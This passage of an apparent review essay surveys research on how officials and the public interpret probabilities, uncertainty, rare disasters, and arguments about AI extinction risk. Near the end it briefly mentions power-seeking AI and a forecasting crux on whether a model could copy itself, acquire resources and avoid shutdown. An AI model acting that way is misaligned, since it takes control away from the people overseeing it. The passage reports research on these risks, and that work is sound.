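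Friedman and colleagues left open why numbers had this effect. Numbers may have let readers work out the 52%, which they could not calculate from "likely" and "very likely". The two groups may also have been responding to different odds. The British analysts in Ho's study took "likely" to mean about 74% and "very likely" about 83%, which would give the raid a 62% chance of success. They also took "unlikely" to mean about 28%, while the numerical version put the risk of harming civilians at 35%. If the American officers read the phrases in the same way, the verbal version implied better odds than the numerical one, and some of the added caution among officers given numbers was a correct response to worse odds.

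### When officials supply the numbers

Officials also make their own estimates, and using numbers to do so caused a problem in a second experiment. Friedman and colleagues asked the War College students and 1,561 people online how likely each of 35 statements was to be true. Most of the statements were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. Half of the participants answered with percentages, and the other half chose from seven phrases.

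The researchers graded the answers with Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between an estimate and the truth, so lower is better. A 90% estimate scores (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used phrases. Their answers were more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for officials who used phrases, and this extra certainty explained their worse scores. The weakest participants accounted for most of the gap. Among those who scored better than the median, using numbers made no reliable difference. The size of the gap also depends on the method used to convert phrases into percentages, and two other methods reduced it to 6% and 8%.

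Friedman (2025) measured this overconfidence on a larger scale in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Between 2015 and 2023, he surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners who were attending four defence colleges. The officials made 63,130 judgements about more than 250 questions, most of them factual. He tested their calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities matched how often the statements were true.

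Officials were overconfident in their probability judgments. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of participants would have scored better by answering 50% to everything. Officials had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. They were also overconfident when they chose phrases instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

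Before the survey, Friedman gave a randomly chosen group of officials some advice that took about two minutes to read. It showed them how overconfident earlier participants had been and explained that almost all of them would have scored better with less extreme answers. This group averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not see the advice (lower is better), and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but the group still did worse than someone who answered 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted.

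These were also quick answers to survey questions. Officials making real decisions can consult colleagues and check their facts. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts found that the forecasts were underconfident. The survey results are better evidence about an official's first reaction to a claim in a meeting than about an agency's finished report.

Friedman also found that officials tended to give too high a probability to whichever statement they were asked about. Some estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than the Islamic State since 2010, while others estimated the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false. If so, people may rate an AI catastrophe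 as more likely when a survey asks for the chance that it happens than when it asks for the chance of avoiding it.

His practical advice is harder to apply to AI. He suggests that officials who think something unlikely should put its chance closer to 40% than to 10%. That makes sense for questions like his, because many came in opposite pairs, so about half of those statements were true. For rare disasters, the same rule would put the chance of almost any danger close to 50%.

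### The confidence behind a probability

Two people can give the same probability for different reasons. One election analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance because a careful study shows that the race is level, and another might say 50% because she knows nothing about it. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish probability, the chance that a statement is true, from confidence, which is how sound a basis the analyst has for estimating that chance. They divide confidence into three parts, which can vary separately.

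- **Reliability of the evidence** is how far the estimate depends on facts about the case rather than on prior assumptions. In 2007, Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, was practically certain that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons programme. He reported this with low confidence because he could not find the programme's other parts, and President George W. Bush decided not to bomb it.
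- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how widely informed people could differ. During the search for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA team gave a 95% chance that he was in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad, while the agency's deputy director said 60%.
- **Responsiveness to new information** is how much the estimate might change with further study. President Obama first asked for more intelligence on Abbottabad. By spring 2011 his officials had run out of useful ways to get it, so he had little to gain by waiting and ordered the raid.

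People often treat low confidence as low probability. A senator might hear that the evidence for an AI catastrophe is speculative and conclude that the chance is tiny, but weak evidence could equally mean that the estimate is too low. In standard decision theory, expected loss depends on the probability, not on how confident anyone is in it. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that confidence still matters for ethical and political reasons, since many people object to a government that imposes burdens without solid evidence. With AI, this objection could count against restricting companies or against letting them expose the public to a danger that nobody can measure well.

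Officials respond to these distinctions. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 War College students three scenarios, about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a terrorist threat to air travel. They randomly varied the probability by 15 percentage points and separately varied what analysts reported about the reliability of the evidence, the amount of disagreement and the chance that further study would change the estimate. A higher probability, less disagreement and a smaller chance of revision each affected support for acting. The effect of more reliable evidence on support narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but more reliable evidence did affect how politically difficult the students thought the decision would be.

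### Experts who disagree and experts who give a range

"Between 10% and 25%" can describe one expert who is unsure or two who disagree. The average may be the same, but experiments suggest that people might react differently to the two cases.

In the War College experiment, some officials read that there was "significant" disagreement among the analysts and others that there was little. When further investigation might change the estimate, most officials wanted to wait for more information, and disagreement made almost no difference (5.32 compared with 5.19 on the seven-point scale). When further investigation was unlikely to change it, officials who had read about significant disagreement were more inclined to wait than the others (5.01 compared with 4.31). They may have hoped to find out why the analysts disagreed, as Obama did when he asked about the gap between 60% and 95%.

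A range from a single source seems to do less harm. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or past global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. A second group saw the figure with a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third saw it with a statement that it was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

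On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague warning. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. The range had no effect on trust in the people who wrote the report. The warning lowered that trust slightly, but a second experiment did not find this effect. That experiment also compared narrower and wider ranges, and the width made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was.

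The second result is less reassuring, because if readers barely notice the width of a range, an expert who says "1% to 50%" may seem about as well informed as one who says "10% to 12%". The experiments also dealt with past and present facts, which someone could in principle check. Readers might be less forgiving of a range for an event that has never happened.

Neither study directly compared disagreement with a range. One measured officials' wish to wait and the other measured the public's trust, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

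### Policymakers and forecasts in Paris

An official may fully understand a forecast and still give it little weight. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) studied this in *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, interviewing 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. Over half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

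Each policymaker first estimated the chances that the world would warm by less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C by 2100 if countries carried out their pledges. Only 18% gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the rest. The policymakers then saw the forecasts of 30 climate models for a future in which global emissions stayed roughly constant after 2030, and estimated the four probabilities again for that future.

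After seeing the forecasts, 19% of the policymakers adopted them almost exactly, 61% moved towards them, and 18% did not change any of their four estimates. By the researchers' measure, the average gap between the policymakers' estimates and the forecasts shrank by about a fifth, and the new estimates were closer to the old ones than to the forecasts. European business students preparing for a mock climate negotiation started with similar beliefs but ended closer to the forecasts.

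Bosetti and colleagues suggest several reasons. The policymakers were more confident than the students in their first answers, and negotiators may have hesitated to depart from their country's official position. The second set of estimates was also conditional on constant emissions, and a negotiator who doubted that emissions would stay constant might have let that doubt affect her answer, so some of the policymakers may have been less stubborn than they appear. Readers face the same difficulty in setting aside doubts about a condition when they estimate Carlsmith's later steps.

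The display also affected how policymakers responded. One group saw a box covering the middle 90% of the forecasts, with a line at the mean. Another also saw the few models that fell outside the box, and a third saw a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw all the dots were more likely to move towards the forecasts, except for warming of more than 4°C. The students responded about equally to all three displays, so a test on students alone would have missed the benefit. These figures come from a preprint, and the journal later issued a correction to the published version.

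### Reading "10 to 25%"

None of these experiments tested a message about AI, so what follows is inference. Suppose a briefing puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at "10 to 25%".

Officials should understand the numerical range more accurately than they would a verbal description. The range covers parts of both "very unlikely" and "unlikely" on the American intelligence scale, and the British scale has no term for some of it. But an official still can't tell from the numbers whether one expert is unsure or several disagree. If she assumes that they disagree, she may want to wait for a consensus that further research is unlikely to produce. In the rescue story, waiting meant leaving the soldiers at their base, but with AI it could mean opposite things, delaying a new law or delaying the release of a new model. The experiments with officials don't show which of these a cautious legislator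 would choose.

She is also unlikely to adopt the estimate in full. If she started at 1% and moved a fifth of the way towards the middle of the range, she would end up at about 4%. She might well move less, because the Paris forecasts came from established climate models, while an AI estimate is largely a matter of judgement.

Showing each expert's estimate as a separate dot might help, as it did in Paris, if all the experts were answering the same question. The dots could move the official's estimate closer to the experts', but they could also make disagreement more visible and so make her more inclined to wait. A writer can reduce the ambiguity by adding a sentence on where the range comes from, what evidence supports it and whether a year of research would probably narrow it.

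Sometimes the official doesn't need a narrower range. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a policy would halve its probability. The policy would prevent an expected loss of $50 billion if the chance is 10%, and $125 billion if it is 25%. If the policy costs $20 billion, it is worth adopting at either end of the range, so disagreement among the experts is no reason to delay. If it costs $80 billion, it is worth adopting at 25% but not at 10%, and it might be worth waiting for research that could settle which figure is closer.

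## How people weigh very large, distant and unprecedented harms

Expected-loss calculations give a 1% chance of a harm one-hundredth the weight of a certainty and count every death equally. People seldom weigh risks this way, even when they understand and accept the numbers. They may give a small probability several times its proper weight or ignore it, and a harm that feels remote may matter less to them than a smaller one that feels close.

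### When 1% counts as 4%, and when it counts as nothing

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured how much weight 25 graduate students gave to stated probabilities. A computer showed each student a gamble, such as a 1% chance of losing $400, next to a series of certain losses. The student's choices revealed which certain loss seemed as bad as the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman fitted this formula to the answers:

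w(p) = p^δ ÷ (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

p is the stated probability and w(p) is its decision weight, or how much it counts in the choice. If δ were 1, every probability would count at face value. For losses, the median student had a δ of 0.69. With p at 0.01, the numerator is 0.01^0.69, or 0.042, and the denominator is (0.042 + 0.993)^(1/0.69), or 1.051. Dividing gives 0.040, so a loss that students knew had a 1% chance counted as if the chance were roughly 4%. The same formula turns 5% into 11% and 50% into 45%.

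If this pattern holds for AI, people would value eliminating a small risk much more than reducing a larger one by the same amount. Cutting a risk from 1% to zero removes four points of decision weight, while cutting it from 5% to 4% removes about one and a half. Supporters of most AI policies could not honestly promise to eliminate the risk.

The 4% figure is uncertain, however, because Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the students' answers at 1% were uneven. The students considered a 1% chance of losing $200 (an expected loss of $2) as bad as losing $3 for certain, and a 1% chance of losing $400 (an expected loss of $4) as bad as losing $14 for certain. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether.

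People are more likely to neglect a rare risk when they learn about it from experience than when they read the odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students choices between two options. Half read the odds. The others pressed two buttons as often as they liked, seeing one possible result each time, and then chose which option to play for money. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who pressed the buttons.

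Many students in the second group had never seen the bad result. They typically looked at about seven results for each option, which leaves a 48% chance of missing a one-in-ten event. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) dispute Fox and Hadar's claim that such small samples explain the whole effect. Either way, a human lifetime is a small sample for rare disasters. If a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, it takes 69 years to have an even chance of seeing one.

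Homeowners behave similarly. *The Role of Insurance in Reducing Losses from Extreme Events* (Kunreuther, 2015) reports that most people in flood-prone parts of the United States do not buy flood insurance voluntarily until a flood has damaged their home, even when it is heavily subsidized. Many then give it up. Of 841,000 policies that Americans took out in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year and 20% after eight, although some owners will have moved house. In the Californian counties affected by the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, the share of homes with earthquake insurance rose from 22% just beforehand to 37% four years later. By 2015, after two decades without a severe earthquake, only 10% of homeowners in the state's seismic areas had it.

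People may dismiss a risk because its probability falls below their threshold of concern. Robinson and Botzen (2018), in *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, describe this as treating any such probability as zero, which makes protection seem unnecessary. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that the effort of finding out the true probability of a rare event can also put people off insurance, even at a good price.

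People can differ sharply over the same risk. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against a 1% chance of a loss. Some bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss, and the split persisted through 50 rounds. An average can hide such a split. If half of an audience ignored a 1% risk and the other half treated it as 8%, the average would be 4%, which matches neither group's view.

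An AI catastrophe has no precedent, so people first learn about it from a description. A voter who reads that the chance is 1% may, like McClelland's bidders, either worry a great deal or dismiss it. She then goes back to learning from experience, and each year she uses AI without a disaster is another uneventful result, as it is for a homeowner who has never had a flood. Extinction is an extreme case because no living person could have experienced it.

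Uncertainty about the odds may make people more careful. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an insurance experiment with large stakes, in which more people were willing to pay for coverage when the probabilities were ambiguous than when they were exact, and those who would pay offered more. In the War College experiment, disagreement among analysts instead made some officials want to wait, but waiting was arguably the cautious choice before a hostage raid, as buying insurance is for a homeowner.

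How seriously people take a risk also depends on the period its probability covers. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) cites evidence that managers take an earthquake more seriously when told it has a 1-in-5 chance of happening over 25 years than when told 1 in 100 each year, though the two figures describe nearly the same risk. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% by 2070 would be about 0.1% a year if the danger were spread evenly, which is low enough for many people to ignore. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) says it is unclear whether the effect of using the longer period lasts.

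### Millions, billions and everyone

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to respond to a harm without much regard to the number of victims. Kunreuther and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the value of airport safety equipment. One group read that it would save 150 lives, and other groups read that it would save a percentage of those 150 lives, from 85% to 98%. People who read any figure above 90% valued the equipment more highly than those who read that it would save all 150, because a figure like 98% sounds like a great success, while 150 lives is hard to judge on its own.

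That experiment shows that people can struggle to judge how large a number is when they have nothing to compare it with. But it compared 150 lives with slightly fewer, so it does not show how people respond when one disaster is a thousand times larger than another.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who chose the second and third considered extinction uniquely bad, because they judged the loss of the last 20% to be worse than the loss of the first 80%.

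Other groups read altered versions. One group read a version in which the victims were zebras, and another read one in which the catastrophe left people unable to have children but did not kill them. A third group was reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from losing most of its people but would have no future after extinction. A fourth was told that humanity, if it survived, would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share of each group that considered extinction uniquely bad.

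| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Promise of a near-perfect future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

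All the increases among the public were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the United States. The researchers recruited the last group, which had only 71 people, through a newsletter on effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) and social media groups on existential risk.

In a world of eight billion people, the first difference, between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of people, is 6.4 billion deaths. The second, between that catastrophe and extinction, is 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts only the people alive today should judge the first to be greater, so the majority's answer is not scope insensitivity. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original comparison, thought the second was greater because extinction would also end humanity's future, so the disagreement is about how much that future matters.

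Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. Reminding participants of the long term roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad, which supports this conclusion. But even after the reminder, half of the British participants and three-fifths of the Americans did not agree with him. Telling participants that the future would be near-perfect had a larger effect, but it also changed the scenario they were judging. A person could reasonably consider extinction uniquely bad if it prevented a utopia, but less bad if the future would be much like the present.

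Advocates for AI safety can justify acting without Parfit's argument, because even if only people now alive count, a small chance of extinction means a very large number of expected deaths. The argument matters more when governments must choose between risks. Someone who agrees with Parfit might put much more money into preventing extinction than into preventing a pandemic that would kill 80% of humanity, while someone who counts only present lives would treat the two as similar.

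### Making a distant risk feel close

People may also discount a harm because of its psychological distance, which is how far away it feels in time, place, social connection or likelihood. Distant events tend to seem abstract. Personal experience can make them more concrete, but people have to decide whether to prevent a catastrophe before they experience it.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested whether writing a story could serve as a substitute. Their system uses a language model to help people imagine a policy risk affecting their own lives. A participant answers questions about her circumstances, the system uses her answers to write an opening, and she continues the story. When she pauses, it suggests a few more words, which she can accept or ignore. The researchers designed it to supply events and physical details and to leave thoughts and feelings to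 the writer.

The first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding. One group spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a specialist after cuts to medical training grants. A second group read an existing story about a girl whose doctors cured her cancer with a new therapy. A third used the system to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same design but was about a cyberattack on satellites, and its comparison text was a scenario from a NATO workshop.

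The table shows how much higher the As-If Machine group scored than each other group, in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary. An effect of 0.38 would put the average person in the As-If Machine group above about 65% of the comparison group, if the scores followed a bell curve.

| Measure | Comparison group | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Read a story on the topic | 0.36 | 0.38 |
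| How close the risk felt | Wrote on an unrelated topic | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy | Read a story on the topic | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy | Wrote on an unrelated topic | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Writing made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it increased policy support much more for satellite security than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people's views on science funding were already more settled. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in people's views on it. The effects on attitudes to science funding came from people who knew little about the subject, and were close to zero among the rest. However, the two experiments measured policy support with different questions, which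 may also explain part of the difference.

The comparison with a story on the topic is less clear for science funding, because the two texts differed in more than personal detail, with one describing harm from cuts and the other a successful treatment. In both experiments, the researchers measured attitudes immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that specific details can make a story less credible. Some participants said the 14-month wait helped them imagine the problem, while others found it unrealistic. In the satellite experiment, 37% of the substantive complaints were about implausibility, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Extra detail made people judge an event as more likely in the conjunction experiments, but these complaints show that it also gives readers something specific to reject.

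A personal story can also distract people from the policy it is meant to illustrate. In the first experiment, 13% of the complaints came from people who had focused on their own predicament and paid less attention to science funding. In the second, 17% of the complaints were that the story described personal disruption without explaining how an attack had caused it or how better security could have prevented it. Similarly, a voter who vividly imagines losing her job to an AI system might not learn which law would help.

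These problems could be worse with extinction. A story about one person's life focuses on immediate suffering, which most of Schubert's participants already had in mind, and it can't cover the future that humanity would lose. Feeling close to a risk also isn't evidence that it is likely. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use such a system to make an invented risk feel personal. The system might therefore create unfounded fear as well as help people take a neglected danger seriously.

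### Caring about extinction without putting it first

Surveys contradict the idea that public pressure over AI is weak because people can't care about a distant catastrophe. In a study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% considered human extinction bad. When asked how strongly they felt that it needed to be prevented, participants averaged 6.0 on a seven-point scale.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 92% of 185 Americans thought that humanity could do something to reduce the risk of human extinction, and 63% agreed that doing so should be society's "very highest priority". The median participant thought that the world spent 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and should spend 11%.

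Answers were different when people had to compare extinction with other problems. A second sample of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower.

The median American in each of these two surveys put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5%, so its low ranking was not because people considered it almost impossible. But when the researchers asked the first group how likely extinction would have to be to become the top priority, the median answer was 30%. In a survey of 143 people in China, the corresponding medians were 15% and 40%. Thresholds this high are hard to justify by expected deaths alone, since even a 5% chance would mean 400 million expected deaths. They are easier to understand if respondents give priority to people suffering now,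 or doubt that governments know how to reduce the risk. Coleman and colleagues did not examine either possibility closely.

In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people. They said how likely that risk would have to be to become the top priority, and then answered the same question about extinction. Considering the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, so people responded to the difference in scale. But the comparison had no clear effect on how participants chose between spending on extinction risks and spending on five other issues. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour extinction risks, the group that had considered the city averaged 0.64 and the other group 0.54.

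The second experiment gave people 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-loss calculations, and 85% answered at least two of three practice problems correctly. The training did not change their priorities, which averaged −0.69 with it and −0.68 without it. It did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. Teaching officials to calculate expected losses could therefore make some of them less worried about AI.

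Coleman and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. The groups that received neither the city question nor the training averaged 0.54 in one experiment and −0.68 in the other, on what appears to be the same scale. That gap is about twelve times the effect of the city question. The experiments took place two months apart, with different participants and a different question order. In the first, participants had just imagined a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, but nobody tested whether this caused the difference.

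## Whether arguments change public estimates of AI risk

Coleman and colleagues' lesson in calculating expected losses lowered people's estimates of the chance of extinction. Advocates use arguments to try to raise such estimates. Researchers have tested whether this works by asking people for a probability before and after presenting the case for AI risk. They have presented it through a short argument that people read alone, a public event lasting about an hour, and eight weeks of paid debate.

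### A short argument, read alone

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four informal surveys of about 570 Americans by AI Impacts, a research group that had just collected the main arguments for AI risk. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

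In the main survey of 500 people, starting estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. After people read the arguments, the average rose by 1.3 percentage points. About 100 people (20%) gave a higher probability, about 75 (15%) gave a lower one, and the other 65% did not change their answer. If those who changed their answers had been equally likely to move in either direction, a gap at least this large between increases and decreases would appear about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the arguments raised estimates.

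One of the eleven arguments was a control. The survey introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Only two arguments did worse at raising estimates, roughly as expected of a control, but people rated only two as more compelling. Perhaps they found the claim about music convincing but didn't think it made AI more dangerous. If so, ratings of how compelling an argument is are a poor guide to whether it changes people's minds.

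The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for example through catastrophic tools or the speed of change. Arguments about dangerous new agents, such as AI as a second intelligent species, came next. Carlsmith's case belongs mostly to this second group, since it depends on AI systems that seek power. However, only about 45 people read each argument, so a few different answers could have changed the ranking.

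The appeal to expert opinion came last, although advocates often use it. Its wording may explain why. A reader who commented on the survey noted that the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. More than half of the respondents had started above 5%, so they would have lowered their estimates if they moved towards that figure. The climate negotiators in Paris also moved towards the forecasts they saw. The same argument might well raise estimates among people who start at 1%.

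Field gave AI researchers and engineers short readings on AI safety. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Most participants responded well to the readings, especially an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment.

Larger experiments have tested the related worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments. They had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants who read dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about current problems.

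### Adding the other side

In the first AI Impacts survey, by contrast, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Many of those who lowered theirs said the argument was fairly compelling. That version listed counterarguments under each argument. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall.

A split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen by chance only about one time in 80, so people in the first survey probably became less worried. It is less certain that the counterarguments caused the change, because people weren't randomly assigned to see them. That explanation fits support theory, since the counterarguments spelled out ways to avoid a catastrophe. The counterarguments also went unanswered, and another commenter suggested following each one with a reply, which might cancel or reverse its effect.

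Counterarguments did not have this effect at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised several objections, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

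*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports survey answers from 89 people who responded both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. After the event, 29 people chose a higher range than before, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

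At Harvard, Soares could answer each objection as it came up, while people in the first AI Impacts survey read objections that nobody answered. That could explain why estimates rose at Harvard and fell in the survey, but the audiences, questions and formats also differed. An experiment could test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same argument alone, with objections, or with objections and replies.

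### Who moved at Harvard

People who knew least about the subject moved most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
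| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers left more worried than the self-described experts. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections. A simpler explanation is that people who already knew the arguments had taken them into account before they arrived. The fall among experts comes from two people. If each person's estimate had been equally likely to rise or fall, both would have fallen a quarter of the time.

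Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the whole audience, people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that they had really changed their beliefs. But a newcomer who simply went along with a persuasive speaker might give the same answers.

The Harvard audience chose to attend a talk about a book that predicts everyone's death, and the median attendee already put the risk between 40% and 60% on arrival. AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%, though their question did not assume that companies would be unimpeded. The Harvard results therefore can't show how much an hour's discussion would change a typical voter's estimate, because a typical voter might not attend such a talk, or might dispute the argument if they did.

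Without a control group, the results also can't show that the arguments caused the change. Attendees knew which answer the speaker hoped for, and they may have felt some pressure to give it even though the survey was anonymous. Only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room completed both surveys. Forty answered only the first, and if they left unconvinced, the reported rise is too large. The researchers were the speaker and moderator. They did not follow up to see whether the new estimates lasted.

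Kestin and Soares report that the observed shifts, 29 rises and 6 falls, are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if they were equally likely to move either way. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the ratio is not evidence against social pressure or missing responses, which would also produce more rises than falls.

### Eight weeks of debate

If people fail to agree because they have too little time, a longer discussion should bring them together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes such a discussion, held in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had previously put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

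The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The participants read background material, debated on a private forum and met one-to-one on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. They were paid by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

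Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them citing policy responses to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take the risk more seriously. People who warn about AI risk can therefore lower their own estimates when others act on the warnings.

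Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found a similar result in an earlier and larger tournament. Specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither group materially changed the other's estimates.

In the 2023 project, misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason, because each side could summarise most of the other's arguments accurately. The two groups also agreed about much of the future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, they disagreed about four later questions:

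- how long it would take AI to surpass people at everything that matters, including physical tasks
- how likely such systems were to develop goals that would lead them to kill everyone
- whether killing every last person would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger.

Timing accounts for much of the gap. The groups also considered a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group gave these a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%, but the concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected most of it afterwards. The median concerned participant said AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

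The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. One sceptic, called Flint in the report, gave the finding a 1% chance and would have raised their estimate of catastrophe only from 1.1% to 1.3% if it came true. These forecasts date from spring 2023, and the participants might answer differently after seeing later systems.

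### The chain itself as a point of dispute

Participants also disagreed about how far to trust multi-step arguments. Three sceptics said their main disagreement with the concerned group was about the long chain of things that would have to go wrong, and sceptics in general doubted that such chains were useful for forecasting. They were more willing to change their minds after a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

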